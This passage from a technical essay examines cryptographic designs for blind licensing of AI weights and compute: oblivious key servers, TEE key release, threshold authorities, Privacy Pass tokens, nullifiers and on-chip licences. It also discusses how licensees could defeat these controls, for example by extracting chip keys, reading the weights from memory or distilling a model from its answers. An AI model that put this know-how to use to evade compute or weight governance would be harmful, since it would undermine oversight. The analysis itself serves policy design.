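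The authority also cannot tell whether a request is for a small model or a more capable one. Jarecki and colleagues give each client its own $k$, but a licensing authority would more likely use one $k$ for many licensees, so that a developer could publish a single file for all of them. A licence to open a small translation model could then also be used to open the most capable model under the same $k$. Using a separate $k$ for each class of model would prevent this, but the authority would then learn which class was requested.

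The authority also becomes a threat to the developer, because the security proof does not protect a file from an attacker who holds both the file and the current $k$. In cloud storage, separate companies can run the key server and the file store, so this risk may be acceptable. With weights that anyone can download, the authority has the file too. In the basic scheme, it must still know or guess the file's name to recompute the key. In the updatable scheme, it only needs to read $w$ from the top of the file and compute $H(w^k)$.

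A long random secret $\sigma$, known only to the developer and its customers, can protect files here too. In the updatable scheme, the developer could derive the file key as $H(\sigma, w^k)$, which would stay the same when $k$ changes because $w^k$ does. Opening the file would then require the consent of both developer and authority, and a thief would need both secrets. The Austrian cryptography company TACEO uses a similar pair in a service for identity systems, where a user's key and a network's key together produce a nullifier, a value that reveals a second use of the same right without naming the user. Someone who steals the user's key still can't work out the user's past nullifiers without the network. For weights, adding $\sigma$ has no effect on copying, since every licensee ends up with both $\sigma$ and $w^k$.

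### Releasing the key only into protected hardware

To limit copying, the file key must be kept where the licensee cannot read it. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), released an open standard for doing this, called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The customer's machine starts the approved software in a TEE and requests a single-use random challenge from the key server. The processor then signs a statement containing the challenge, a hash of the running software and a public key for receiving the answer. The graphics chip adds its own evidence if the policy requires it. The server checks the signatures, the hash and whether the hardware's certificates have been revoked. If every check passes, it encrypts the file key so that only that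 TEE can read it.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes much the same sequence for developers who want to run proprietary models on a customer's machines. Its companion page, *Required Capabilities*, calls for logging every key release without recording the keys, weights or prompts.

OPAQUE's Imran Siddique sums up the purpose as "WCM protects the model from the customer". An oblivious key server protects the customer from the key server, so a blind licensing authority would need both. Nobody appears to have published a system that combines them, but the parts would fit together as follows:

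1. The software inside the TEE picks $r$ and computes $u=w^r$.
2. The processor signs a statement containing the authority's challenge, the software hash and $u$.
3. The authority checks the statement and the licence, and returns $u^k$.
4. The software removes the blinding, decrypts the weights and keeps $r$ and the file key inside the TEE.

The signed statement has to include $u$. Otherwise a licensee could start the approved software just to get the statement, send a request blinded with an $r$ it chose itself, and receive the key outside the TEE. With $u$ in the statement, the machine's operator sees $w$, $w^r$ and $w^{rk}$ but not $r$, and computing $w^k$ from these would require solving a Diffie-Hellman problem. The blinding would therefore also protect the key in transit, as the extra encryption in OPAQUE's standard does.

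The standard's manifests would have to change, because each one names a particular model and lists the software that may run it, so the key server knows which model it is unlocking. A blind authority would instead have to approve a general program that can load many models, and it would depend heavily on that program. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique warns that a matching hash identifies the software without showing that it is safe. An approved program that can export the weights can still do so from inside a TEE.

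Licences under the standard also expire. The protected software must renew its permission at set intervals, and if the permission lapses, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Siddique cautions that a status change in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from the machine's memory, so the wipe would need to be tested on real equipment.

OPAQUE says that it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs in one ordinary Python process with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check on the graphics chip. When Siddique ran an example from it, the server released the key to the approved software and refused after the software's hash changed. This result confirms the decision logic but provides little evidence about the hardware.

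The hardware is the weak point because attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and a licensee that owns the machine can attack it in private for as long as it likes. With one extracted signing key, the licensee could pose as an approved TEE, collect a file key and publish it. The authority could then refuse that chip, but it couldn't recall the file.

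### Splitting the secret among several authorities

A TEE does nothing to stop the authority from opening files itself. One way to limit that power is to divide $k$ among $n$ authorities so that any $t+1$ of them can answer a request and any $t$ learn nothing about $k$. Jarecki and colleagues use a standard method for this, Shamir's secret sharing. Take a polynomial $f$ of degree $t$ with $f(0)=k$ and random values for its other coefficients, and give authority $i$ the share $k_i=f(i)$. It takes $t+1$ points to fix the polynomial. For a set $S$ of $t+1$ authorities, each one computes a coefficient

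$$\lambda_i=\prod_{j\in S,\;j\neq i}\frac{j}{j-i}$$

and answers the blinded request $a$ with

$$b_i=a^{\lambda_i k_i}.$$

The coefficients satisfy $\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_i k_i=k$, so multiplying the answers together gives $a^k$. The licensee removes the blinding as usual.

Suppose there are three authorities, any two of which are enough, and the polynomial is $f(z)=7+3z$ modulo 11. Their shares are 10, 2 and 5. If authorities 1 and 3 answer, the coefficients are $\lambda_1=7$ and $\lambda_3=5$. The licensee's request in the earlier example was 3. Working modulo 23, authority 1 returns $3^{70}\equiv 12$ and authority 3 returns $3^{25}\equiv 4$. Their product is $48\equiv 2$, which is what the single server sent.

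The authorities can create their shares jointly, so that $k$ never exists in one place. They can also refresh the shares periodically, so that a thief would have to steal $t+1$ of them between refreshes. A relay can multiply the authorities' answers together, which lets the licensee's software work as if there were only one server. For three authorities out of five, the multiplication took 0.16 milliseconds.

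TACEO already runs a service like this, but for identity, not weights. Its *Distributed Nullifiers* lists zkPassport and World, Sam Altman's identity project, as users. According to The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation* (2026), the network's independent operators include the Ethereum company Nethermind and a faculty of the Czech Technical University in Prague. World ID had nearly 18 million users by the company's count. In January 2026 the security firm Least Authority completed an audit of one component, the circuits that prove each nullifier correct, which it describes in *TACEO* (2026).

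Most of the delay comes from the distance between the client and the servers. TACEO worked through an example with 13 servers spread between Frankfurt and Sydney and a client in Graz. A request that needed seven servers took about 315 milliseconds, including 2.6 milliseconds of computation by the servers. A request that needed nine took about 515 milliseconds. The client has to make two round trips because the servers jointly produce a single proof that they used the right secret. Half a second is still very short compared with the time it takes to download a large model.

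The choice of threshold is harder and more political. If five governments shared $k$ and any three could answer, three of them could together open a public weight file from a fourth. IPTF, a privacy group in the Ethereum project, warns about this kind of collusion. Three could also block a licence by refusing to take part. Requiring all five would make secret cooperation much less likely, but any one government could then stop every licence, either deliberately or because its server failed. A developer's secret $\sigma$ would help protect the weights under either rule, as long as none of the governments was also a customer.

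### Weights that fail without permission

Encryption protects weights only until someone opens them. In Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, the aim is a model that anyone can download and run but that needs new permission for every input. The user sends the owner $h(x)$, a hash of the input $x$. The owner returns a signature on it,

$$p_x=\mathrm{Sign}(h(x)),$$

and the model gives a good answer only when it receives $x$ together with $p_x$.

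The owner therefore never sees the prompt, although it can hash likely prompts and look for a match. A blind signature would prevent this matching. The owner would lose little control, because nobody can judge from a hash whether a request is harmful. It could no longer spot repeated inputs, but it could still count signatures and charge for them.

Enforcing the rule is much harder than signing the permission. If the file contains an ordinary signature check, the user can find it and delete it. Cheng and colleagues argue that the check has to run so deeply through the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model. They prove that this is possible given indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. No practical version exists for programs the size of a language model.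 Their alternatives rest on quite different things:

| How the model enforces permission | What it rests on | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled software | Nobody working out how to remove the check | A hash of each input |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip maker and the chip's signing key | A hash of each input |
| Computing on encrypted data | Mathematics | A hash of each input, and the answer |
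| Hidden fingerprints | Fear of losing a deposit | A log of authorised uses |

Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, lets the user run a model without decrypting its weights. The result is also encrypted, and only the owner can decrypt it. Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 and judged the method infeasible for full-scale language models. That has changed somewhat. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Belfort now runs an eight-billion-parameter Llama model entirely on encrypted data, at two words or word fragments a second. In that system the user holds the decryption key, which protects the prompt. To protect the weights, the owner would have to hold the key instead and would read every answer, which would be worse for a blind authority than an ordinary key server.

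Cheng and colleagues developed the fingerprint version furthest. The owner trains the model to give secret responses to secret prompts, and inspectors later send those prompts to public services. A service that gives the right response without a matching record of permission loses its deposit. If a service skips authorisation for a fraction $\alpha$ of its queries, it escapes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. A service that cheats on 5% of queries therefore has about a 0.6% chance of escaping a hundred tests. A model with seven billion parameters could hold about a thousand fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy, and a substantial share survived further training. But fingerprinting reveals misuse only after the fact, and never when someone runs the model in private. With blind signatures, the inspector would also have no readable log to check, and would have to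 ask the service for the signature itself.

Even perfect enforcement would leave a way around. A licensee can collect authorised answers and train its own model on them. Cheng and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, a number of answers on the order of

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough for a copy with average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d$ measures the complexity of the family of models. They conclude that owners have to ration permissions. A blind issuer can do that for each licensee, but can't easily stop several licensees from pooling their answers.

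In November 2026, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, tried a simpler approach that uses a pseudorandom function directly. The owner shrinks the numbers in certain layers by a factor $\alpha$, which a later layer has to undo by multiplying by $1/\alpha$. The owner splits that correction in two:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}=r_{\text{file}}\times r_{\text{key}}.$$

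The file contains only $r_{\text{file}}$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.2, the full correction is $1/0.2 = 5$, and with a secret factor of 20 the file contains $5/20 = 0.25$. The owner computes each secret factor from a master key with HMAC, a pseudorandom function built from a hash function. Every user receives the same list of factors, encrypted with that user's own key.

The scheme is not blind, since the owner issues everything and knows which model each user has. With an OPRF, the authority could help a licensee compute one secret seed for a model without learning which model it was, and the licensee's software could expand the seed into all the factors. The developer would also need the seed to prepare the file.

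Song and colleagues tested six small image classifiers. With the right secret factors, accuracy fell by an average of 0.01 percentage points, but running time nearly doubled, from 209 to 391 milliseconds. Almost all of the slowdown came from the scheme's other disguises. A tool that watched the model run still recovered 48.9% of its weights. The researchers also tried guessing the factors with 100 labelled images and up to 2,000 attempts. With ten factors, all three trials restored at least 90% of the original accuracy. With 352 factors, none did, and average accuracy stayed below 2%.

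An attacker would probably need far fewer attempts than that last result suggests. The search used only the model's error on the sample images, but someone who has taken the software apart could also calculate how the error changes with each factor. The factors also don't have to be exact, whereas an encryption key that is even slightly wrong produces noise. In the more sensitive of two layouts, the model kept 90% of its accuracy with every factor about 3% too high or nearly 5% too low.

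Song and colleagues assume that users will not share their keys, and they leave revocation to future work. A licensing authority could not make that assumption. A licensee that reads the factors from memory once can multiply them into the weights, which gives it an ordinary model that it can run without anyone's permission.

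## Anonymous tokens for hosted models and rented compute

Hosting a model keeps its weights from the licensee, but the host sees every use. A licensee who wants privacy therefore needs a usage right that nobody can trace back to the request for it. A customer who rents chips from a cloud provider has much the same need, and single-use tokens could meet it in both cases.

### Making a token from an OPRF

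The best-known system of this kind is Privacy Pass. It began as a defence against floods of automated traffic and an alternative to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. Cloudflare, Google and Apple now use and support it, according to Kutyłowski and Sobolewski (2026), in *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic*. The internet standard, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* (Celi, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), has two versions, one of which uses a verifiable OPRF:

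1. The licensee picks a long random number $x$ and, if the issuer approves the application, obtains $F_k(x)$ through the blinded exchange. The pair $(x, F_k(x))$ is the token.
2. Days or weeks later, the licensee shows the pair to a verifier.
3. The verifier computes $F_k(x)$ for itself, compares the two values and checks that nobody has spent $x$ before.

In the earlier example with $H'(x)=3$, the issuer received 13 and returned 9. The verifier would later see $x$ and $H(x,2)$. Since 13 could have come from any input, even an issuer that is also the verifier can't tell which of its past requests produced the token.

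The verifier needs $k$ for the last step. With only the issuer's public key, the verifier would have to test whether the same exponent turns 3 into 2 and $g=4$ into $y=8$. In the large groups that real systems use, nobody has published a feasible way to do that without knowing the exponent. The licensee has a proof from the issuer that the exponents match, but it covers the blinded numbers 13 and 9. Showing it would reveal the 13, and the issuer could look up who had sent it.

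None of this is a problem for a company that issues tokens for its own model. An authority that issues them for twenty separate hosts must either give every host a copy of $k$, which would let any host make as many tokens as it liked, or check each token itself. If it checks them itself, it learns where and when licensees spend them, and all twenty hosts stop whenever its server fails.

### Blind signatures, which anyone can check

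The other version of the standard uses an RSA blind signature. The issuer picks two large primes $p$ and $q$ and publishes their product $N$ along with a number $e$. It keeps a number $d$ secret, chosen so that $ed$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(p-1)(q-1)$. Raising a number to the powers $e$ and $d$ in either order, modulo $N$, gives back the original number. The issuer's signature on a message $m$ is $s=m^d$, and anyone can check it by confirming that $s^e=m$.

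To get a signature on a message that the issuer cannot see, the licensee picks a random $r$ and sends $m'$. The issuer signs it and returns $s'$, and the licensee divides by $r$:

$$m'=m\,r^{e},\qquad s'=(m')^{d}=m^{d}\,r,\qquad s=\frac{s'}{r}=m^{d}\pmod N.$$

If $p=3$ and $q=11$, then $N=33$ and $(p-1)(q-1)=20$. With $e=3$, the secret is $d=7$, because $3\times 7=21$. If the message is $m=5$ and the licensee picks $r=2$, it sends $5\times 2^3=40\equiv 7$. The issuer returns $7^7\equiv 28$, and the licensee divides by 2 to get the signature 14. A verifier who knows only 33 and 3 computes $14^3=2744=83\times 33+5$ and recovers the message. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, but not the message 5 or the signature 14.

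The blinding is as strong as in the OPRF. The licensee would also have sent 7 if its message had been 10 and its random number $r$ had been 16, and every other message that shares no factor with 33 has an $r$ that gives 7. Patton (2026) points out in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that the hiding needs no assumption about the attacker's computing power. In practice, $m$ is a hash of the token's random number, and as in the OPRF, the hashing stops licensees from combining signatures.

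An RSA signature with a 2048-bit key, the size in the standard, takes 256 bytes, compared with 48 for the OPRF's output. For an authority with many hosts, the extra size seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of having verifiers that can check tokens but not make them.

### Do the attacks of 2026 matter?

Anyone who can factor $N$ can work out $d$ and forge tokens. Factoring $N=33$ takes a moment, and people are becoming able to factor larger numbers. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that this was the second record in 16 days. In November, Google DeepMind's agents and human cryptographers reduced the resources needed for two attacks on 1024-bit RSA. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit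 RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that one attack forges signatures and the other factors keys, and that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* that the forgery still takes about four billion requests. If those are requests for signatures, a blind issuer should take attacks of this type seriously, because it can't inspect what it signs. But it can count the tokens it issues, and limiting each licensee to a few thousand a month would stop an attacker long before four billion requests.

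The 2026 attacks therefore do not break the keys that Privacy Pass uses. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring website, estimates that factoring a 2048-bit number with the best public method would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. Rumours of a much faster method spread in late November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a fast way to factor on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) identifies six Google papers as a likely source of the rumours. According to Charles Guillemet of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, those papers only give a more rigorous mathematical basis for the existing method's running time. *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) notes that nobody had shown a break of RSA-2048 as of December 5.

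A new authority should still not plan to use RSA for long. NIST intends to discourage it from 2030 and disallow it from 2035. If RSA were broken sooner, attackers could forge new tokens but could not link old ones to the people who requested them. Patton thinks tokens are an unlikely first target for a quantum computer, since impersonating Google would be worth far more. This argument is weaker if the tokens give access to restricted AI models.

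### Catching a token used twice

A token is data, so a licensee can copy it. The simplest defence is for the verifier to keep a list of spent tokens and refuse any $x$ already on it. A billion 32-byte entries take 32 gigabytes, which is manageable. When the issuer changes its key, the verifier can delete the old list and stop accepting unspent tokens issued under the old key.

If there are several hosts, they have to share one list of spent tokens, or a licensee could spend the same token once at each. Privacy Pass avoids the need for a shared list by letting a host send a challenge first. The licensee builds the token around that challenge, so the token can't be used at any other host. The issuer still can't see which host the token is for, but the licensee has to choose a host before requesting the token.

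Another approach lets a cheater succeed briefly and then exposes it. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, use this method, called a rate-limit nullifier, in a 2026 proposal for paying for language models anonymously. (Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs.) Each user has a secret $u$ and numbers its requests $i=0,1,2,\dots$ For each request it calculates

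$$z=\mathrm{Hash}(u,i),\qquad h=\mathrm{Hash}(\text{message}),\qquad v=u+zh,$$

and sends the host $h$, $v$ and the nullifier $\mathrm{Hash}(z)$. The pair $(h,v)$ is a point on a straight line with slope $z$ that crosses the axis at $u$. One point doesn't fix a line. If the user sends a different message under the same number $i$, the nullifier repeats and the host has a second point on the same line.

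Suppose $u=6$ and $z=4$, and the arithmetic is modulo 11. A message with $h=2$ gives $v=14\equiv 3$. Another with $h=5$ gives $v=26\equiv 4$. The slope is $(4-3)/(5-2)=1/3\equiv 4$, so the secret is $3-4\times 2=-5\equiv 6$. An honest user who resends the same message after a dropped connection repeats the first point and reveals nothing new.

Several hosts could use this method without checking a shared list before every answer. They could instead compare nullifiers once a day and punish anyone whose secret was exposed. The cheater would already have the answers by then, so the penalty must exceed the value of a day's stolen use.

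### Unlinkable inference

Some companies already offer anonymous access to language models through a proxy that forwards users' prompts under its own account. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, compare these services to a VPN and note that users have to trust them not to mishandle prompts. The proxy may know both who the user is and what they asked.

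In February 2026, Ken Liu of Stanford and Erik Chi of the University of Michigan presented a design called unlinkable inference, which removes the proxy from the prompt's path. It uses blind signatures, which Mao, Liao and colleagues (2024) had already proposed for chatbots. Their version was partially blind, meaning the issuer sees part of what it signs, and it limited each subscriber to a set number of requests or amount of text. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* builds anonymous credits from Privacy Pass. Liu and Chi, however, run a working chat service.

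In the Open Anonymity Project's *Open Anonymity Station*, a user obtains blind-signed tickets from an issuer and later gives some of them to a server called a station. The station checks the signatures and uses its own account with OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, to create a short-lived API key. The user then sends prompts directly with that key, so the prompts never pass through the station. The project's *oa-chat* describes a further check, in which a program in protected AMD hardware uses evidence from the model provider's own systems to confirm that a station owns its keys and has the right privacy settings.

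The project describes the result as the provider seeing a hundred requests without knowing whether they came from a hundred people or from one. This is true across separate sessions, but within a session every prompt carries the same temporary key, so the provider can treat the whole conversation as one person's. The text of a prompt can also reveal who wrote it. In Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren't Private*, Liu gives the example of someone who uploads a CV and then asks for an hour of therapy.

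A host can cancel a temporary key if someone abuses the model, but it can't ban the person, who may return with another ticket. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, acknowledges the same limit for bots that visit websites. It supports neither deny lists nor audits of their behaviour.

Apple went further in Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too large for a phone to handle. A device authorises each request with a single-use credential based on RSA blind signatures, and a relay run by another company hides the device's network address. The model runs on attested servers designed so that Apple's staff can't read the prompt. This works because Apple controls the phone, the server and the model. An authority that licensed other companies' models would have to persuade each company to build something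 similar.

### Deposits, refunds and penalties

Crapis and Buterin use deposits to discourage abuse. A user puts money into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold funds, and the contract adds $\mathrm{Hash}(u)$ to a public list. With each prompt, the user sends a zero-knowledge proof that their entry is on the list, that the nullifier and the point $(h,v)$ are correct, and that enough money is left. The host can verify these claims without learning anything else from the proof.

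It is hard to charge for a language model in advance because nobody knows how long the answer will be. Each request therefore reserves a maximum price $C_{\max}$, and the host afterwards signs a refund for whatever the answer did not use. For request number $i$, a user with deposit $D$ and total refunds $R$ has to prove that

$$(i+1)\,C_{\max}\le D+R.$$

If the maximum is one dollar and a typical answer costs 20 cents, a deposit of \$100 covers 100 requests before any refunds arrive. With a refund of 80 cents after every answer, it covers 496. The last 80 cents stay unused because another request would require a one-dollar reservation.

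Anyone who recovers $u$ from a repeated nullifier can claim the deposit. The host can destroy a second stake if the user breaks its rules, for example by asking how to build a weapon. It can't collect this stake, so it doesn't profit from false accusations. Each time it destroys a stake, it publishes the nullifier and, if it chooses, some evidence, so outsiders can see how often it punishes users.

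Their post does not explain how the contract finds the right stake to destroy when the nullifier hides its owner. One solution would be for users to prove, with each request and before any withdrawal, that none of their nullifiers is on the punished list. That proof would get longer as the user's history grew.

One reader of the post also pointed out that users could deliberately expose their own secret and recover the deposit before the host had collected its payment. Another reader, a former Hugging Face engineer, objected that only the host knows what an answer cost, and that anonymous users who dispute a refund must give up their anonymity. The engineer suggested flat prices for a few fixed answer lengths, which would raise costs by an estimated 20–40% but stop refunds from leaking information about the request.

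For licensing, the public list may be the most useful part of the design. An authority could keep the list itself, add only approved applicants and delete anyone whose licence it withdrew. The deleted user's next proof would fail. If the authority issued blind tokens instead, it couldn't cancel the ones a particular licensee already had, because it wouldn't know which they were.

| System | Issuer | Intermediary | Model host |
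|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinkable inference | Who asked for tickets, how many and when | Valid tickets and the temporary key, but no prompts | All prompts in one session, with no account name |
| ZK API usage credits | The deposit and the blockchain address that paid it | None | Each prompt, its cost and a nullifier |
| Private Cloud Compute | Which device asked for credentials | The network address and an encrypted request | The prompt, inside protected hardware only |

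The table describes what each system's messages reveal. In unlinkable inference, the provider also receives the user's network address unless the user hides it some other way.

### Credentials for many uses

A licensee with a thousand tokens has to request and store all thousand. The IETF considered replacing them with a single anonymous credential. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies one that a client can use up to a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the uses. The IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on it on July 22, 2026. According to the history page of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group stopped because it could not find an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers.

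Patton's slides show where the weakness lies. Each time the client uses the credential, it reveals a tag to prevent double use. In the notation used here, with a client secret $u$ and a counter $n$, the tag is

$$t=H(\text{context})^{1/(u+n)}.$$

A quantum computer could solve for $u+n$ from a tag. If two tags gave 5,000,017 and 5,000,042, and each credential allowed a hundred uses, both tags almost certainly came from the same client. A host could store tags now and link them years later. The slides also describe a replacement that uses a random polynomial, but the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of uses.

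*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) avoids the problem by giving the client a new token after each payment. The client reveals the old token's nullifier and the amount it wants to spend, and proves that its balance is large enough. The issuer then signs a new token for the remainder without seeing the balance or the new nullifier. It can also return part of the payment. A client with 1,000 credits might reserve 50 for a long answer, use 30 and get 20 back, leaving a token worth 970. Patton finds that a quantum attacker could forge credits but still couldn't link a client's payments.

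This suits hosted models well, and Schlesinger and Katz list API credits as an intended use. But checking a payment requires the issuer's private key, so an authority would have to take part in every transaction at every host. A client can also spend zero credits to get a new token that nobody can link to the old one. The draft recommends this as a secure way to transfer credits to someone else, but a government worried about resale would probably want to remove the feature. The design is not yet a standard. The February 2026 version was an individual draft due to expire in August, and *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) proposed a way to fit the design into Privacy Pass.

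### Renting accelerators by the token

Nobody appears to have published a system of blind tokens for licensed computing power, but one could be built from the same parts. Suppose an authority lets each token permit 100 hours on one accelerator, the type of chip that trains and runs AI models. A week-long run on 20,000 chips takes $20{,}000\times 168=3.36$ million accelerator-hours, or 33,600 tokens. The authority checks the applicant, deducts 33,600 tokens from the applicant's allowance and signs that many blinded numbers. The signatures total less than nine megabytes.

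The licensee can take its tokens to any approved cloud provider. The tokens should be blind RSA signatures or something similar that providers can check without the authority's secret key, because a provider with that key could make extra tokens and sell more computing than the authority had allowed. Providers also need a shared list of spent tokens. If the authority ran the list, it would learn which provider had accepted each token and when, but the token itself would not show who had obtained it.

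A dishonest provider could take a token, refuse the job and spend the token on another customer's work. To prevent this, the licensee can generate a new pair of signing keys for each token and use the public key as the token's $x$. It then uses the private key to sign a job order that names the provider and the job. No one else can spend the token on a different job, because they lack the private key needed to sign a new order.

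If a machine fails 30 hours into a 100-hour block, the licensee loses the remaining 70 hours. Smaller blocks would waste less but require more tokens. Anonymous credits would allow exact refunds, but the authority would have to approve each payment and would see its size.

Whatever form the token takes, it proves only that the authority approved somebody for a certain amount of computing. The provider needs to know a good deal more to run the job and charge for it:

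| Information | Why the provider needs it | Can the customer hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and payment details | To collect payment and check sanctions lists | Only by paying in advance, where the law allows anonymous customers |
| Number and type of chips, start and finish times | To reserve machines and meter their use | No |
| Which machines exchange data | To place the job on machines with fast connections | No |
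| Program, weights and training data | To store them and load them onto the machines | A TEE and encryption can hide the contents, but not the size |

Blinding loses much of its value if the provider knows the customer's name. If the authority's log shows that a company received 33,600 tokens in March, and a provider's accounts show the same company spending 33,600 in April, anyone with both records can match them without breaking any cryptography. Prepaid accounts would remove the name, but few providers would rent 20,000 scarce chips to an anonymous customer, and a government that restricts chip exports would be unlikely to allow it. Even with named accounts, the tokens would keep the choice of provider and the dates of spending out of the authority's own records of each licensee, though an authority with the power to demand customer accounts could get both from the provider.

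## Licences that an AI chip checks for itself

A company that owns its chips has no cloud provider to check a token, so the chip has to do the checking. In offline licensing, the chip meters its own work and stops when its signed licence runs out. Researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two American think tanks, proposed this in January 2024. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) notes that CNAS also wanted chips to produce evidence of how much computation or which dataset a training run had used, and that operators who refused to report could lose their licences. An authority that received such reports would not be blind, but the licence itself requires much less information.

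### A licence in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. The signed file contains the usual device and licence numbers, plus an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. Petrie's example allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion a second. Cycle counts don't show what kind of work a chip is doing, but every AI chip can count cycles, and the design only needs to switch chips on or off.

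When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its permanent memory for another licence. It checks the signature and both numbers, and rejects an implausible allowance, such as a negative one. It then records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter. The chip loses any unused allowance when it is switched off.

The design requires a chip to run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, block a return to older firmware that lacks the licence check, and have some permanent memory that its owner can't rewrite. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100, an AI chip, lists the first two features. Petrie infers that the H100 also has the third, because it must record the oldest firmware version it will accept.

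It is unclear how much of that memory is free. An owner who could restore an old copy of the licence record could reuse one licence forever, so Petrie suggests keeping the record in fuses, which can't be reset once blown. A chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses, one per licence, a chip that runs for five years needs licences that last 18 days each. If a regulator stopped issuing licences in an emergency, chips might keep running for up to 18 days, or longer if their owners had saved some up. To discourage saving, Petrie suggests that the regulator send new licences only after a chip attests that it has used its old ones.

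Someone with physical access to the chip could also attack the meter's wiring or the halting mechanism. Petrie expected such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but this judgement was not based on tests.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggested a fallback in which the chip generates a random number and the regulator signs it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) builds a more secure design around the same idea and moves the check from firmware into the circuits. Each chip contains thousands of small "security blocks", and each block controls some simple but essential function, such as routing data left or right. A block's allowance is zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority. If the authority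 approves, it returns a signature on the number. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it lets through.

An old licence is useless because it matches an old number. Petrie estimates the chance that a new number matches any earlier licence at about one in $10^{25}$, even after five years of licensing a million chips. The block therefore needs no permanent record of the licences it has used.

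The manufacturer wires the authority's public key into the circuit, so the block contains no secret for an attacker to extract. To unlock a chip, the attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the logic beside them, and repeat this for each chip. Petrie's main concern is a secret project with a billion dollars trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Each block has about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up around 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100.

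No chip on the market does any of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, treats Petrie's design as the most detailed of its kind and describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones.

### Why an OPRF output makes a poor licence

If the licence for a random number $x$ were $F_k(x)$ instead of a signature, every chip would need the authority's secret key $k$ to check it, just as a host needs the key to check OPRF tokens. An attacker who opened one chip and read $k$ could then make licences for all of them. A host can keep $k$ in a guarded data centre, but the people with the most to gain from $k$ would have the chips on their own premises.

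The manufacturer could give each chip a different key, so that opening one chip would unlock only that chip. Petrie recommends unique secrets for any design that stores secrets on a chip. But then the applicant has to identify the chip so that the authority knows which key to use.

A chip could check an OPRF answer without the key $k$ if it did the blinding itself, because it would then know the blinded number that the issuer's proof refers to. But the proof would then serve the same purpose as an ordinary signature on the chip's number, so the OPRF would add nothing.

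### Signing a number the authority cannot see

A blind signature keeps the secret off the chip and the chip's number away from the authority. Petrie does not propose a blind version, but the RSA blind signatures that Privacy Pass uses for tokens would fit the embedded design:

1. A security block generates its random number and passes it to the owner's computer.
2. The computer hashes the number, blinds the hash and sends it to the authority under the owner's name.
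3. The authority checks that the owner has licences left, deducts one and signs.
4. The computer removes the blinding, checks the signature and passes it to the block.
5. The block checks the signature against the built-in public key and adds the fixed amount to its allowance.

The chip takes no part in the blinding and receives an ordinary signature, so its circuits would be the same without blinding.

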